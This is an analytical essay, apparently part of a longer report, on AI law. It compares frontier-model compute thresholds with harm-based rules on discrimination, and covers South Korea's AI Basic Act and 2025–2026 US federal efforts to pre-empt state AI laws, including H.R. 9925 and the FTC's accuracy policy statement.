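In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues for keeping the two kinds of law separate. She sponsored a Virginia bill on high-risk AI decisions that the governor vetoed in 2025. In her view, frontier laws impose exceptional duties, which only exceptional dangers can justify. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data come from how people use a system and can involve models of any size. If legislators added those harms to frontier laws, the category would become a catch-all, and many developers would have to prepare for catastrophes that their models couldn't cause. She would leave discrimination to laws such as Colorado's and Illinois's, with cross-references where the two kinds of law meet.

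This seems right for most cases. The résumé-screening model in the first test case needs its selection rates measured, and a bioweapons evaluation of it would be useless. The large model in the second case needs to be secured and tested before anyone knows who will use it. Imposing both sets of duties on both companies would mostly add paperwork.

However, keeping the layers separate leaves gaps between them. For example, Colorado's act doesn't require an AI company to help an employer explain how the company's chatbot ranked résumés, and hardly any rule in either layer covers a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline. Cross-references could help if they carried information between the layers, for instance by requiring the developer of a large general-purpose model to publish what it knows about bias. That would add a duty to the frontier layer, which Maldonado wants to keep narrow.

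Maldonado also wants Congress to replace the compute threshold with a capability-based definition that CAISI would keep up to date. She would tie the definition to abilities relevant to the risks in the law, which is better than using a general score. However, developers could no longer tell from compute alone whether the law applied.

### Both triggers in South Korea

South Korea put both layers into one statute, the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The compute-based part applies from 10^26 operations, the same threshold the American states use, but the implementing decree adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Developers of such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the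 results to the science ministry.

The harm-based part covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Operators must manage the risks, be able to explain results, protect users and provide human oversight. A third set of rules requires providers of generative AI to tell users about it and mark its output. Realistic deepfakes must carry a label that people can readily notice.

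Both of the heavier parts apply to very little so far. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported officials as saying that no model in the world yet met the test for the compute-based duties. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 took more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train, so either the officials lacked the figures or the additional conditions excluded it. On the harm-based side, a system may fall outside the high-impact category if a human makes the final decision. An employer with the résumé model could probably avoid the category by having a recruiter approve each rejection, even if the recruiter nearly always agreed with the score.

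Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the "users" whom the act protects are mostly organisations such as hospitals and banks, rather than the patients and borrowers affected by their decisions. Start-ups complained that the act was vague and left them little time to prepare. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is almost no evidence from enforcement yet. The act shows that a legislature can pass both kinds of rule together, but putting them in one statute didn't prevent exemptions from greatly weakening both.

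### Federal attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped states from enforcing many rules of both kinds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later attempts at pre-emption have been more selective.

| Federal measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Effect on state rules about AI use | Position in December 2026 |
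|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Exposes them to lawsuits | Exposes them to lawsuits | In force, but repeals nothing |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Would override them | General laws survive, some AI-specific ones might not | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would replace them for three years | Survive | Not enacted |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Little or none | Threatens rules against algorithmic discrimination | Still a proposal |
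| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Would replace most of their duties | Survive | Not enacted, under revision |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Stronger ones survive | States keep room for their own safeguards | No bill text yet |

### The order and the March recommendations

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

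The order targeted the two kinds of rule through different agencies. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and so could affect frontier laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". That instruction targeted Colorado's 2024 act, which, according to the order, made companies build ideological bias into models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the act did not expressly require this, though it required measures against algorithmic discrimination.

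Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but lawsuits and the loss of grants can still make a state reconsider its laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, and the state replaced its act before any court had ruled on the merits. At the end of November, no court had yet established the task force's legal theory.

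In recommendations sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but could not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. The second limit could threaten many harm-based rules. For example, an employer may lawfully reject an applicant without telling her how it read her résumé, so a state law requiring notice only when software was involved might count as an undue burden. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Only Congress could enact it, so in practice it gave legislators a starting point.

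### The FTC and Colorado

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about accuracy in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the agency relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Its reasoning is roughly as follows. Customers expect an AI system to give them the most accurate answer it can. A state ban on algorithmic discrimination may lead a company to adjust accurate answers because they produce uneven results between groups. If the company does this without telling its customers, it deceives them. A state law that requires the adjustment therefore conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

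Accuracy and equal results are in tension, but the agency's own summary weakens the conclusion. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully disclosing what its model is designed to do. A company that adjusts its tool to comply with state law and says so could then obey both laws, so it is hard to see why the state's law would have to yield.

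The summary names Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example, but the duties left after the revision don't require anyone to change a model's output. Other laws against discriminatory results, such as Illinois's law for employers, seem to fit the agency's theory better.

EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the federal government must legislate if it wants to pre-empt state AI laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in comments filed with allied organisations, also objected on free-speech grounds. It argued that the proposed statement would make the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that a company might change its model's answers on disputed subjects to avoid an investigation. The proposed statement barely affects frontier laws, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change a model's outputs.

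### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that used the states' 10^26 compute threshold and would have created federal duties on transparency, audits and incidents. In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

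The distinction between development and use didn't match the one between catastrophic and everyday harm. Besides California's frontier law, Trahan's office listed two other state laws that the draft would have affected. One, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data, much as Gebru and her co-authors had wanted. The other was part of SB 942, on marking synthetic content. Under the draft, federal rules on catastrophic risk would have come partly in exchange for suspending state rules on more ordinary harms. This is the clearest case of the two kinds of rule competing, and it resulted from how legislators drafted the pre-emption clause.

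Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Labour unions and consumer groups also objected, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Safety advocates had mixed views. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall.

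### H.R. 9925

The sponsors then took the frontier provisions out of the draft and introduced them separately on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, has three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | Release reports and incident reports |
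| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending would be in the middle tier but would escape the heavier duties in all three states. The penalties are also higher. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. For the top tier, the verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a substantive test that none of the state laws contains. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days, and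 no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

The bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. California's whistleblower protections would apparently survive, because they aren't in any of the three areas. So would laws on deployers and users, civil rights laws, protections for children and rules on states' own use of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive too, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. The pre-emption section has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

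Its wording creates a gap that affects the third test case. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Suppose a state learned that a distilled model trained with 2×10^24 operations could help people make a biological weapon, and wanted its developer to publish a safety plan. The developer would have no federal duty to publish one, and the state apparently couldn't require it. The headings in the section containing the ban refer to "frontier AI", so a court might read the ban more narrowly.

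The government also couldn't close the gap by lowering the threshold. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute figure, but not lower it, to keep it aligned with catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would take more efficient algorithms into account, even though they are a reason to lower the figure. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that the law would never expand to cover them, which is a reasonable aim, but the restriction would also leave efficient and distilled models outside the law unless Congress amended it.

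The incident-reporting area is loosely drafted too. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophic ones. The bill might therefore prevent a state from requiring developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged adults to harm themselves, though the state could still act to protect children.

### A floor or a ceiling

Congress hadn't passed any of this by early December 2026. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators still disagreed over how far a safety bill should go, according to Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

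Democrats will then control the House, and the bargain is already changing. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave states room for their own safeguards.

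A floor is easy to apply when laws differ only by a number. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not. A floor is harder to apply when laws differ in kind. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, while H.R. 9925 would also have a verifier judge the framework itself, but only for the largest companies. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could depend on the developer.

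Any bill will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for lighter regulation. A federal floor would make a veto more likely, because it would preserve much of the variation between state laws that the administration has spent a year trying to remove.
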